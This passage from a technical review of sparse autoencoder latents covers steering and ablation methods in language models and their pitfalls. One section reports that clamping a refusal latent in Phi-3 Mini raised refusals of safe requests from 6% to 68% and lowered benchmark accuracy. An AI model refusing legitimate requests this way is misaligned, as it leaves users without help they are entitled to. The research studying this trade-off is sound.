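To test the meanings directly, Wieciech and colleagues sampled 150 latents that fired on both sides and gave two language-model judges 12 passages from each side, without labels or activation strengths. The judges described each side and then classified how the two sides were related. For comparison, the judges did the same for randomly paired sides of different latents, for AbsTopK latents, and for pairs of latents with nearly opposite decoder directions from the ordinary gated SAE.

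Of the 135 latents on which the judges reached a consensus, only 2 had sides with opposite meanings. The judges classified the two sides as unrelated in 64% of the latents, compared with 65% of the random pairings, 59% of the AbsTopK latents and 63% of the opposite pairs from the gated SAE. The clearest case of opposite meanings that the researchers describe, which may have been one of these two, is a latent with concrete, countable plural nouns on one side and abstract ones on the other. An example they picked by hand before the audit is more typical. One side fires on text about an education-reform campaign and the other on text about media owned by Rupert Murdoch.

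The two judges agreed only moderately, and they recognised two sets of passages from the *same* side of a latent as related only 75% of the time. Only 36% of the latents had two sides that both judges could interpret even partially, so the true share of unrelated sides may be lower than 64%. But both judges correctly identified all four clear opposites included as a check, and their errors should affect the random pairings just as much. A latent like the man-and-woman one is therefore possible but not typical.

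#### Opposite effects without opposite meanings

The two sides of a signed latent had opposite effects on the model's output. Wieciech and colleagues set each latent to a range of positive and negative values and recorded how the log-probability of every next token changed. The changes at the two extremes had an average correlation of about −0.83, so tokens that became more likely in one direction generally became less likely in the other. Pushing the same distance either way along a random direction instead produced changes with a positive correlation of 0.35 to 0.49, because both pushes mainly damaged the prediction.

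The nearly opposite pairs from the gated SAE also gave positive correlations, from 0.38 to 0.71. The researchers conclude that a signed latent works as a two-way control while a pair of standard latents doesn't. But having two latents can't be the reason in itself, because if two decoder directions are exactly opposite, pushing along each in turn is the same as pushing one signed latent both ways. These pairs may not have been close enough to opposite, or the edits may have been too large for the effects to reverse.

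### What a minus sign licenses

Subtracting a decoder direction $d$ is a sound way to reduce what a latent writes, as long as the amount subtracted doesn't exceed the latent's activation. If a latent is active at 3, subtracting $3d$ is the same as ablating it. Subtracting $5d$ also adds $-2d$, which this latent never writes. A very small step along $-d$ has roughly the opposite effect of the same step along $+d$, because the model's output is roughly linear over short distances. This is true of any direction, meaningful or not, but it can fail at the strengths researchers use for steering, as the random directions in the experiment above show.

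A latent's label does not justify giving $-d$ the opposite label. If a latent with decoder direction $d$ fires on formal text, subtracting $d$ might make the output informal, but it might also make it ungrammatical or change the subject. The sensible next step is to look for another latent whose decoder direction has a high positive cosine with $-d$, and to read the text that activates it. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found that latents with more similar decoder directions tended to have more similar written explanations, which gives this approach some support. The rank correlation was only 0.42, though, so the second latent's label needs its own tests.

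Even when each side of a direction has its own label, the labels may hold only within one document. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues describe a pair of latents in Gemma 2 2B with opposite directions. In one text the pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. Steering towards either latent of such a pair often moved the model's continuation towards the idea that latent had tracked earlier in the same text. A language-model judge could nearly always identify which latent a continuation matched when given examples from that text, but with examples from other texts it couldn't do so in 53% to 80% of cases, depending on the pair.

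## How errors in a direction affect steering

The result of a steering experiment depends on the direction, how the experimenter applies it, and the steering strength. An error in the direction is easy to mistake for a badly chosen strength, because either can leave the output unchanged or turn it into nonsense.

### Adding and clamping

Let $\hat d$ be a latent's decoder direction at length 1. Additive steering replaces the activation $h$ at each token with

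$$h' = h + c\,\hat d$$

where $c$ is the coefficient. Every token gets the same push, whether or not the latent was already active. Clamping instead fixes the latent at a value $\alpha$, so the push $\alpha - f(h)$ depends on the latent's own activation $f(h)$. With $\alpha = 8$, a token on which the latent is silent gets a push of 8, a token on which it fires at 5 gets 3, and a token on which it fires at 10 gets −2.

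To clamp a latent, the experimenter encodes the activation, records the reconstruction error, changes that latent, decodes, and adds the error back. Without the last step, the model would run on the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of the activation, which damages the output even when no latent is changed.

The evidence on whether adding or clamping works better is split. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark described below, gave adding an average score of 0.165 and clamping 0.088 on Gemma 2 models. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to reproduce the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration with an Eiffel Tower latent in Llama 3.1 8B, and found that clamping made the model mention the tower more often without making the text less fluent. The clamping formula printed in *AxBench* leaves out the encoder's bias and threshold, which may explain part of the disagreement.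 If Wu and colleagues' code did the same, clamping would have shifted the activation by varying amounts even on tokens where the latent was inactive. That would fit their odd finding that very low clamp values affected the model much as very high ones did.

Experimenters also choose which tokens to edit. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steer every token, including the prompt, the chat-format markers and each generated token, and Jørgensen and Hansen also clamp on every token. The model then processes the question with altered activations, and each new token draws on earlier steered tokens. A coefficient that works in this setup may be too weak or too strong for an experiment that edits only the answer.

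### How large a push is

A steering coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing the norm, or length, of the activation it modifies. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured average norms of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B at the layers they steered. An added vector of norm 10 would be more than a quarter of the average norm in the Llama model but less than 1% of it in the Qwen model.

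In a space with thousands of dimensions, a decoder direction is usually close to a right angle with the activation. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the ratio of the steered norm to the original one:

$$\frac{\lVert h' \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert} \approx \sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{c}{\lVert h \rVert}\right)^2}$$

For $c = 1000$ and a norm of 1,577, the formula gives a ratio of $\sqrt{1 + 0.634^2} \approx 1.18$, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured 1.57. They attribute the difference to generated tokens, which have a lower average norm of about 840, but they also report measuring the ratio on prompt tokens. A more likely explanation is that a few prompt tokens with very large norms raise the average, while most have a norm near 840. With a norm of 840, the formula gives 1.55 at $c = 1000$ and 1.16 at $c = 500$, close to the measured 1.57 and 1.17. An average norm can therefore make a push look much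 weaker than it is on most tokens, so a median would be safer.

The ratio matters because later layers normalise the activation before using it. At the measured ratio of 1.57, the activation's original contents reach those layers at about 64% of their usual size.

The useful range of coefficients can be narrow. Louapre found almost no effect below 5. Between 5 and 10, the model mentioned the Eiffel Tower more often but became less fluent and worse at following instructions, and at higher values it repeated the letter "E". The best value was 8.5, a little over half the typical norm at that layer, though this varied with the prompt. At 11, the model produced gibberish when asked who it was, but when asked for business ideas, it gave some that mentioned the tower.

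Multiples of a latent's maximum activation don't transfer well between models either. The best coefficient for the Eiffel Tower latent was 1.8 times its maximum activation. The factor of ten that Anthropic used for the Golden Gate Bridge would have given a coefficient of about 48, well into the range where this model's output broke down. Latents within one model also differ in how strongly they need to be steered. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that the crowding of other decoder directions around a latent's own partly predicts the strength it needs, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. On Qwen3-8B, crowding predicted only whether a latent could steer at all.

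### A direction that is partly wrong

The football latent described earlier has a cosine of 0.857 with its target, "football match", because its decoder direction also contains some of the direction for a goal. Pushing by $c$ along it moves the activation by $0.857c$ towards the target and by about $0.51c$ towards goals. Raising the coefficient to $1.17c$ delivers the full dose to the target, but it also raises the unwanted part to $0.60c$. In general, if $\theta$ is the angle between the direction and its target, the ratio of unwanted to wanted push is $\tan\theta$ at every coefficient:

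| Cosine with target | Push towards target | Push elsewhere | Unwanted push per unit of wanted push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $c$ | 0 | 0 |
| 0.857 | $0.857c$ | $0.51c$ | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | $0.70c$ | $0.71c$ | 1.02 |

When the steering direction has a cosine of 0.7 with the intended direction, the usual threshold for counting two latents as a match, steering moves the activation about as far perpendicular to the intended direction as along it.

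Tuning the coefficient can still help, because the output doesn't change in proportion to it. There may be a value at which the model writes about football and the goal-scoring component is too weak to show. A test that checks only whether the text is about football would not detect that component's effect, since match reports in which somebody always scores would pass. The test also has to measure what else changed.

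If the unwanted part of a direction is spread over many unrelated directions, no single side effect may stand out, but the unwanted part still adds to the distortion. Suppose a model's output breaks down once the steering vector's norm exceeds half the activation's norm. A perfect direction could then move the activation along the target direction by up to 0.5 times the activation's norm, while a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.857 to the target could move it by at most 0.43 times.

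Steering can have side effects even when the direction has been recovered perfectly. Hoang and colleagues note that when a factual latent's effects span several output directions, steering along one direction may also change the probabilities of related answers.

### A direction with the wrong sign

If the cosine is −0.857, steering with a positive coefficient $c$ moves the activation away from the target by $0.857c$. The distortion is as large as with the correct sign. A researcher who tries only positive coefficients would not see the concept at low strengths and would get broken text at high ones, as they would with a direction unrelated to the concept.

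Sweeping negative coefficients as well, or negative values of $\alpha$ when clamping, reveals the error, since the concept should appear on the other side.

A one-sided sweep can also be misleading when the sign is right, because steering towards a behaviour that already appears in nearly every response can't make it much more common. This happened with one of the latents in the steering-grid study.

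### The steering grid

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave three small chat models introspective prompts, such as "What's a question that fascinates you?", and practical ones, such as a request for a tomato soup recipe. Each model answered the introspective prompts in a narrow vocabulary of its own. The researchers found latents that were more active on those answers and labelled them from the texts that activated them most. They then steered under three conditions (one latent, three latents together, and a random direction), each at a range of coefficients. The routine protocol tests only one combination of condition and coefficient.

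#### Varying the coefficient

A Gemma latent labelled "AI self-disclaimer plus human-comparison" gave the cleanest result. The table shows the percentage of 36 responses in each category, from 12 samples on each of three introspective prompts:

| Coefficient | −400 | −200 | −100 | 0 | +100 | +200 | +400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a disclaimer | 2.8 | 61.1 | 77.8 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 55.6 |
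| Written as "we" | 100 | 100 | 86.1 | 5.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flagged as broken | 13.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.9 |

At −200, the vocabulary was almost as varied as in unsteered text, and 88.9% of the responses passed a stricter check for recycled phrases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes only one of two coherent styles that the direction can produce.

The table supports a weaker conclusion, because steering against the disclaimer latent made disclaimers less common, as the label predicts. Every response at −200 was written as "we", but 61.1% still contained a disclaimer, so the new voice didn't replace the disclaimer in most responses. The label doesn't predict the plural voice, however, which fits the earlier point that the negative side of a direction needs its own tests. Coefficients of +100 and +200 left the disclaimer rate at 97.2%, so a researcher who tried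 only those would have concluded that the latent had no effect.

Steering with a Qwen latent labelled "AI self-disclaimer" gave results that conflict more directly with the label. The disclaimer rate fell from 87.5% without steering to 3.1% at −1000, but it also fell to 34.4% at +500 and to zero at +1000. At +500 the model often wrote in a contemplative voice about "deep contemplation and introspection", but most of this text was barely coherent. Its vocabulary was less than half as varied as that of unsteered responses, and only 12 of 96 responses passed the check for recycled phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The conflict with the label therefore appears mostly in broken text, and the latent that steers coherently behaves largely as its label predicts.

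The researchers also set a rule in advance for recognising a coherent switch. Words typical of the latent's usual text had to become at least 30 percentage points less common than at their peak, only a few responses could be broken, and the steered text could be at most twice as surprising to the unsteered model as that model's ordinary output. The Qwen latent fails this rule because its typical words became more common and the steered text was 6.8 times as surprising.

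Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then applied the rule to the 50 top-ranked Qwen latents, using 12,000 responses. It flagged one latent, whose steered output turned out to be single words separated by commas. They attribute the lack of further cases to Qwen's text, which starts repeating phrases before its style can change coherently. They don't estimate how common such switches are, which is reasonable, but the evidence is limited to one clean case measured on three prompts.

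#### Three latents and random directions

The second part of the study suppressed three Qwen latents together, labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". At a coefficient of −500, suppressing any one of them left practical answers intact. When all three were suppressed, some answers kept their layout but were filled with invented codes, such as a soup recipe marked "Level: Beginner (Vc. 100+)".

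Three directions make a larger push than one, so the same coefficient does not give a fair comparison. The length of a sum of three unit vectors is

$$\sqrt{3 + 2(\cos_{12} + \cos_{13} + \cos_{23})}$$

which is 1.91 for these latents. A joint coefficient of −500 is therefore a push of about 955, comparable to −1000 along a single direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared the conditions at that size:

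| Condition | Norm ratio | Responses with placeholder codes | Flagged as broken | Vocabulary diversity (unsteered = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three latents | 1.50 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| One latent | 1.57 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions | 1.58 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 8.5% | 0.65 |

A control test used five other sets of three latents that were active on practical text, with a push of the same size. None of the 360 responses contained placeholder codes, although many were broken in other ways. The size of the push alone therefore doesn't explain the codes.

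The result is based on seven responses, six of which came from two prompts. The uncertainty interval for three latents slightly overlaps the one for a single latent. The detector matches "Vc." followed by a number, a string from one of the joint responses, so the researchers probably wrote the detector after seeing those responses. On Qwen, random directions reduced vocabulary diversity as much as the single latent did and produced broken text more often, so the experiment shows a difference in the *kind* of damage for that model.

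Results from the other two models are better evidence that learned directions do more damage than random ones of the same size. On Gemma's practical prompts, pushing along three latents broke 58.3% of responses, compared with 1.7% for random directions. On Llama, pushing against three latents broke 20.8% of responses, pushing against one broke 12.5%, and random directions broke none. The difference between one and three latents on Llama is too small to distinguish from chance, so adding latents may have mattered only because it made the push larger. The pattern also depends on the sign of the push, since pushing Gemma the other way broke few responses with either the latents or random directions.

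Matching the size of the push also changes the interpretation of positive results. Steering with all three Qwen latents together at +500 produced philosophical vocabulary in 88.9% of practical answers, while steering with one latent at +500 produced it in none. The fair comparison is with the single latent at +1000, which matches the size of the combined push and produced philosophical vocabulary in 55.6% of answers.

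#### Detectors that miss collapse

The repetition detector used in these tables flags a response if it is very short, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or contains a long run of one character. It misses responses that keep repeating whole phrases. With the three Qwen latents at +500, the detector flagged none of the practical answers, although their vocabulary was only 35% as varied as in unsteered text and all of them failed the check for recycled phrases.

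A common alternative is to measure how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model. This can make the problem worse, because it favors recycled phrases, which are easy to predict, over a real change of style. In the screen of 50 latents, the comma-separated words passed this check and the contemplative voice failed it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend comparing the vocabulary diversity of steered answers with that of unsteered answers to the same prompts. They chose the thresholds for their stricter check by inspection and haven't tested them against human ratings.

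### AxBench and a reply to it

Even a well-controlled steering effect may be less useful than asking the model for the behaviour. To compare methods, Wu and colleagues took lists of 500 concepts from the automatic labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. They steered two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B while the models answered ordinary instructions. A language-model judge scored each response 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any score is zero.

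| Method | Average score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | 0.165 |

The difference-in-means method from the previous section needs labelled examples, but it beat the SAE with only 144 per concept. The lowest nonzero score for a response is 1, so the SAE's average of 0.165 means that at most about one in six SAE-steered responses scored above zero.

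Choosing latents by how well they detect a concept did not improve steering. When Wu and colleagues used their labelled examples to pick the best detector for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance, but the steering score was 0.157, slightly lower than with the original latents. They acknowledge that the SAEs' poor results partly reflect Neuronpedia's labels, which often describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

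Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 with a different way of matching latents to labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they calculated the share of tokens in each post on which it fired, and found the tag that this share predicted best. They dropped tags with too few posts, filtered latents by an estimate of their effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. Then they clamped each latent at strengths from 100 to 575, with 20 responses per strength, and chose the best strength for each.

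On Gemma-2-9B, latents from several forums scored about as well as the LoRA score from *AxBench*, though still below prompting. The gap to prompting mostly closed on the score for including the concept. The results also held at a layer not used for tuning. In one response steered with an "alcohol" latent, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then, as intended, added a warning about excessive drinking.

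#### What closed the gap

Jørgensen and Hansen present the scores as charts and don't divide the improvement between its causes, but their comparisons narrow down the possibilities:

- Tuning the strength was probably not the main cause. They describe *AxBench* as using one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues state that they chose it separately for every concept. Random latents with their original Neuronpedia labels also scored about as poorly in the new study as in the old one.
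- Selection mattered even without new labels. The latents that the new method selected steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels.
- The estimate of a latent's effect on the output made only a modest difference, as did the sparsity of the SAE.
- Some of the gain came from easier concepts. Prompting also scored better with the new labels, probably because a tag like "baseball" is easier to understand and to write about than many automatic labels.

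So bad labels and poor selection account for a substantial part of the gap, but nobody has measured how much. The comparison with LoRA is also weaker than it looks, because LoRA was scored on the original concepts and might have improved on the easier tags, as prompting did.

The two studies also test different things. *AxBench* tests how well automatically labelled latents usually steer, and finds that they steer poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen test whether careful matching can find latents that steer well, and on Gemma it can. They couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a public set of SAEs. Louapre steered that model with a different SAE and a hand-picked latent, but basic steering toward the Eiffel Tower scored 0.44 on a similar scale, compared with 1.67 for prompting. Steering with eight Eiffel Tower latents at once added little.

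The automatic judge adds some noise to all of these scores. For example, when an "ornithology" latent led the model to write that Walt Disney began life as a plain little bird, the judge gave the text a zero for including the concept.

### What steering costs

An experiment that scores only the steered behaviour can miss damage to unrelated abilities. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, clamped a latent in the small model Phi-3 Mini to make it refuse harmful requests more often. They also tested the model on general knowledge (the MMLU benchmark) and school mathematics (GSM8K), and compared steering with a system prompt that told it to consider safety:

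| | Unsteered | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

Steering blocked more harmful requests than the system prompt but reduced the model's performance much more. At the stronger setting, knowledge scores fell most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing. The model was answering the benchmark questions incorrectly rather than refusing them, and in the multiple-choice test it chose answer C much more often than the other options. Clamping a refusal latent in Llama 3.1 8B similarly lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 59.1% and GSM8K accuracy from 78.9% to 60.7%.

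Steering with a latent unrelated to refusal can also reduce accuracy. When O'Brien and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini with a latent for Western philosophy, accuracy could fall even more than it did with the refusal latent. In one response, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

These results don't show whether the damage came from unwanted components in the decoder directions or from the strength of the steering. Steering with random directions of matched size would help separate the two, as it did for Gemma and Llama in the steering-grid study. Strength is probably part of the explanation, since Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering reduced instruction-following for every steering method they tested, including those that learned their directions from labelled examples. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier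 flags a prompt as risky. That would leave ordinary prompts unaffected, but the model would still lose accuracy on any harmless prompt flagged by mistake.

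## How errors in a direction affect ablation

Ablation tests whether a latent contributes to the model's predictions on ordinary text. The latent's activation sets the size of the edit, so the experimenter doesn't need to pick a strength, but must still choose what replaces the latent's contribution and what to compare the ablated model with. A mistake in either choice, or an error in the latent's decoder direction, can make the latent look more or less important than it is.

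### Zeroing, averaging and projecting

Take a latent with activation $f$ and a decoder direction $d$ of length 1. Zeroing removes what the latent writes. Mean ablation replaces its activation with the average $\bar f$ over some dataset. Projection removes everything the model's activation contains along $d$:

$$x_{\text{zero}} = x - f\,d, \qquad x_{\text{mean}} = x + (\bar f - f)\,d, \qquad x_{\text{proj}} = x - (x \cdot d)\,d$$

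Suppose $x = 2d_1 + d_2$, where the two directions overlap slightly ($d_1 \cdot d_2 = 0.3$). Zeroing latent 1 leaves $d_2$, so the second feature is intact. Projection subtracts the whole component of $x$ along $d_1$, which is $2 + 0.3 = 2.3$, and leaves $d_2 - 0.3d_1$. Measured along $d_2$, the second feature has dropped from 1 to 0.91, and the activation now contains a negative amount of $d_1$. Projection does the same damage when $x = d_2$ and latent 1 is inactive, a case where zeroing changes nothing.

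Projection can still test whether the model uses anything along a line, whichever latent wrote it, but its effect can't be attributed to any single latent.

Whether zero or the mean is the better replacement depends on the latent's usual values. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) warns that zeroing a direction can raise the loss a lot even when replacing it with a typical constant value would do little harm, which makes the direction look more informative than it is. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found the reverse in image networks, where zeroing did much less damage than inserting the mean. Zero is a normal value for a latent that is inactive on most tokens, but an unusual one for a latent that is active on nearly every token. If a latent is usually inactive, mean ablation switches it on slightly wherever it was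 off.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, point out that zeroing also changes a neuron's value by a different amount on every prompt. They studied neurons that help models judge whether a statement is true, and paired each true statement with a false version. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. Swapping in the false statement's value moves the neuron by 2. Zeroing moves it by 6, three times as far, to a value that neither statement produces. Setting the neuron to its mean is neutral on average but not for each pair. Ablating a latent has the same problem when the latent fires on both prompts being compared.

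### What to compare the result with

An experimenter can run the model on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat x$ with one latent removed, and compare the output with that of the unmodified model. This comparison changes two things at once, since $x = \hat x + \varepsilon$:

$$(\hat x - f\,d) - x = -f\,d - \varepsilon$$

Suppose the model answers 100% of questions correctly when unmodified, 92% when it runs on the full reconstruction, and 90% when the latent is also removed. Removing the latent lowers accuracy by 2 points, but a comparison with the unmodified model would show a 10-point drop. With that comparison, even a latent with no effect would appear to account for 8 points.

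The reconstruction error is often large enough to matter. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported that it accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in their SAEs for Pythia-70M, and that removing it from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that substituting the reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. The gap was generally smaller when the comparison directions resembled real variation in the activations. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the activation can predict a large fraction of the error, so the error isn't just noise.

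The experimenter can fix this either by adding the error back and comparing $x - f\,d$ with $x$, or by comparing two reconstructions, $\hat x - f\,d$ and $\hat x$. The edit is exactly $-f\,d$ in both cases, but later layers may respond differently because the starting points differ. Adding the error back keeps the model's normal behaviour as the reference, but any part of the feature that the SAE missed, such as the part lost to shrinkage, survives the ablation. Comparing two reconstructions avoids this, but measures the latent's effect in a model that is already degraded.

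### When the direction is impure

Neither remedy corrects a bad decoder direction. The football latent fires at 1 whenever the text is about a match ($a$), and its unscaled decoder direction is $a + 0.6b$, where $b$ represents a goal. The table shows what is left of the activation after each kind of ablation, with the error restored:

| Text | Before | Latent zeroed | Direction projected out |
|---|---|---|---|
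| Match without a goal | $a$ | $-0.6b$ | $0.26a - 0.44b$ |
| Match with a goal | $a + b$ | $0.4b$ | $-0.18a + 0.29b$ |

In the match without a goal, the SAE reconstructed $a + 0.6b$, so its error was $-0.6b$, which cancelled the surplus. Zeroing the latent removes the surplus but keeps the error, which leaves $-0.6b$ in an activation that originally had no $b$ component. If the model's prediction of "scored" then falls, a researcher could conclude that the latent was contributing information about goals, even though the model had represented none in this text. Comparing two reconstructions doesn't help, because the baseline then contains the $0.6b$ that the original activation lacked.

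Averaging over many matches can hide the problem. If 60% of the matches have goals, the average amount of $b$ after zeroing is $0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0$, the same as if both concepts had been removed cleanly. But the amount is wrong in every individual match, whether the aim was to remove only the match concept or the goal concept as well.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a more extreme version in trained SAEs. Language models produce enormous values in a few dimensions on certain tokens. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, a single direction $v$ accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance as a result. An SAE can reconstruct this component with one latent along $v$, or with several latents that lean away from $v$ in ways that cancel. The simplest version has two:

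$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

Here $u$ is perpendicular to $v$. To reconstruct $s\,v$, both latents fire at $s/(2\cos\theta)$, and their $u$ components cancel. Removing $d_+$ halves the $v$ component and leaves a $u$ component of $-\tfrac{s}{2}\tan\theta$, whose size at $\theta = 80^\circ$ is 2.8 times that of the original signal. Removing both latents deletes $s\,v$ but leaves no $u$ component, so it causes a much smaller error than removing one.

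Delisle and Tan ranked the latents in their TopK SAEs by how much zeroing each one raised the model's loss. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. To check whether the damage came from losing $v$, they removed only the part of each top latent's contribution perpendicular to $v$. This reproduced 97.5% of the total effect in GPT-2 and 71% to 107% across nine models. That rules out the loss of $v$ as the main cause, but it doesn't show that broken cancellation caused the damage, because an ordinary latent is also almost entirely perpendicular to $v$. The latents' combined contribution gives better evidence of cancellation. For the latents most aligned with $v$, Delisle and Tan took the parts perpendicular to $v$ and divided the sum of their squared lengths by the squared length of their sum. Without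 cancellation the ratio should be about 1, as it was for random sets of latents. It was 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B and 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Removing every latent with a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with $v$ from GPT-2's ranking lowered the average ablation effect of the top 50 from 0.097 to 0.013, and 77.5% of the new top 50 recurred across seeds. Mean ablation didn't fix the original ranking. SAEs with an L1 penalty didn't have this problem, since cancelling latents need larger activations, which the penalty discourages. The Gemma 2 models didn't have it either. Many public dictionaries use normalised activations, which may reduce the problem. In a model with massive activations, though, a large ablation effect is weak evidence that a latent represents something important.

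### When ablation changes nothing

The simplest explanation for a null result is that the latent never fired, so there was nothing to remove. A wrong sign or absorption can cause this. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced a case of absorption in Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where latent 1085, which is specific to that word, fires instead. Ablating latent 1085 damaged the model's answer about the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other latent. The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it writes a similar amount of the feature. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. A null result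 from ablating latent 6510 on "short" therefore doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature.

The check is to record the latent's activation at every position the experiment edits, not just at the last token. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* treats zero-ablation as a sum of edits over all positions, so a latent that is inactive at the last token can still affect the answer through an earlier one.

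A latent may also fire while other latents carry the same feature. If three latents each write one unit and the model needs only one unit to answer correctly, the answer stays correct when any one latent is removed but becomes wrong when all three are. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that an SAE can split a feature this way and still score well on standard evaluations. *SAEBench* (2025) describes a partial form of absorption in which the main latent fires weakly and other latents supply the rest of the feature.

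This kind of redundancy seems to be common. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports a preliminary check in which ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour already tied to it. The study switched to steering, which redundancy doesn't block, but steering tests control and can't replace a test of contribution. A better check is to find other latents that fire on the same inputs and have a positive cosine with the feature's direction, then ablate them together. Marks and colleagues eliminated Pythia-70M's ability to match verbs to their subjects by ablating a few latents, even with the reconstruction errors left in place. Getting the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds of them.

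Later layers can also hide the effect of an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which ablating one attention layer causes another layer to compensate. Normalisation partly explains this, because removing one component of an activation makes the rest relatively larger. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that normalisation can offset around 30% of an attention head's direct effect on average.

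Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of the compensation is already present before the ablation. In Gemma-2-9B, one late neuron normally lowers the margin of the correct true-or-false verdict by 2.1. As they pushed the earlier neurons towards the opposite verdict and beyond, the late neuron's contribution to the margin rose to +3.9. The late neuron was already opposing the earlier signal, so weakening that signal also weakened the opposition. Of 81 later components across four models, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. These proportions apply to one task and only to components they picked for promoting or suppressing words about truth, none of which were SAE latents. To check for compensation, an experimenter can hold the later layers at their unablated values and measure the latent's direct effect on the output. If an effect appears only then, the later layers were cancelling it.

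Finally, the output measure may be too coarse to show an effect. If the correct answer leads by 5 logits and ablation cuts the lead to 2, accuracy stays at 100%. Chanin and colleagues avoided this by measuring the correct letter's logit minus the average logit of the other letters. The edit can also come too late. *SAEBench* notes that ablation-based tests of absorption work only in early and middle layers, probably because the model has already moved the spelling information to the position where it answers. Running the same measurement on an ablation known to have an effect shows whether the measure can detect one.

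### Removing a set of latents

The study by Hoang and colleagues combines several of these precautions. They used three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One was a ReLU SAE, one a TopK SAE and one a Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size. They tested five tasks:

- **Sequence copying:** the model has to continue a repeated string of random words.
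- **Word Content:** the prompt assigns labels to groups of random words, such as "find" for "produce" and "smell", and the model has to label a group hidden among distractors.
- **PrOntoQA:** the model has to apply rules about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin", to new names.
- **Translation:** the prompt gives examples of translated words, followed by a new word.
- **RAVEL:** the model has to name the country a city is in.

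The answers to the first three tasks come entirely from the prompt. A latent could help fetch the answer without representing any particular answer, as a pointer in a program stores the location of a value instead of the value. Hoang and colleagues call such latents pointer-like. Value-like latents are tied to stable information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. Translation involves both kinds of latent.

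For each task except RAVEL, they selected latents that fired on at least 90% of the prompts the model answered correctly, with a similar requirement within groups of related prompts. This gave between 4 and 78 latents per task and SAE. They zeroed each set at the final token, with the reconstruction error added back. As controls, they zeroed 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the latents fired. Accuracy before ablation was 100%, because they kept only prompts that the model got right. Each cell gives the accuracy after ablating the selected set, then the average for the controls, with the number of latents in brackets:

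| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% / 98.3% (5) | 65.1% / 95.7% (5) | 64.3% / 95.8% (4) |
| Word Content | 76.5% / 93.4% (25) | 18.4% / 93.6% (9) | 19.9% / 94.7% (14) |
| PrOntoQA | 71.3% / 94.4% (78) | 47.1% / 95.7% (22) | 17.9% / 92.1% (20) |
| Translation | 89.9% / 98.7% (27) | 72.9% / 98.2% (14) | 66.0% / 97.5% (16) |

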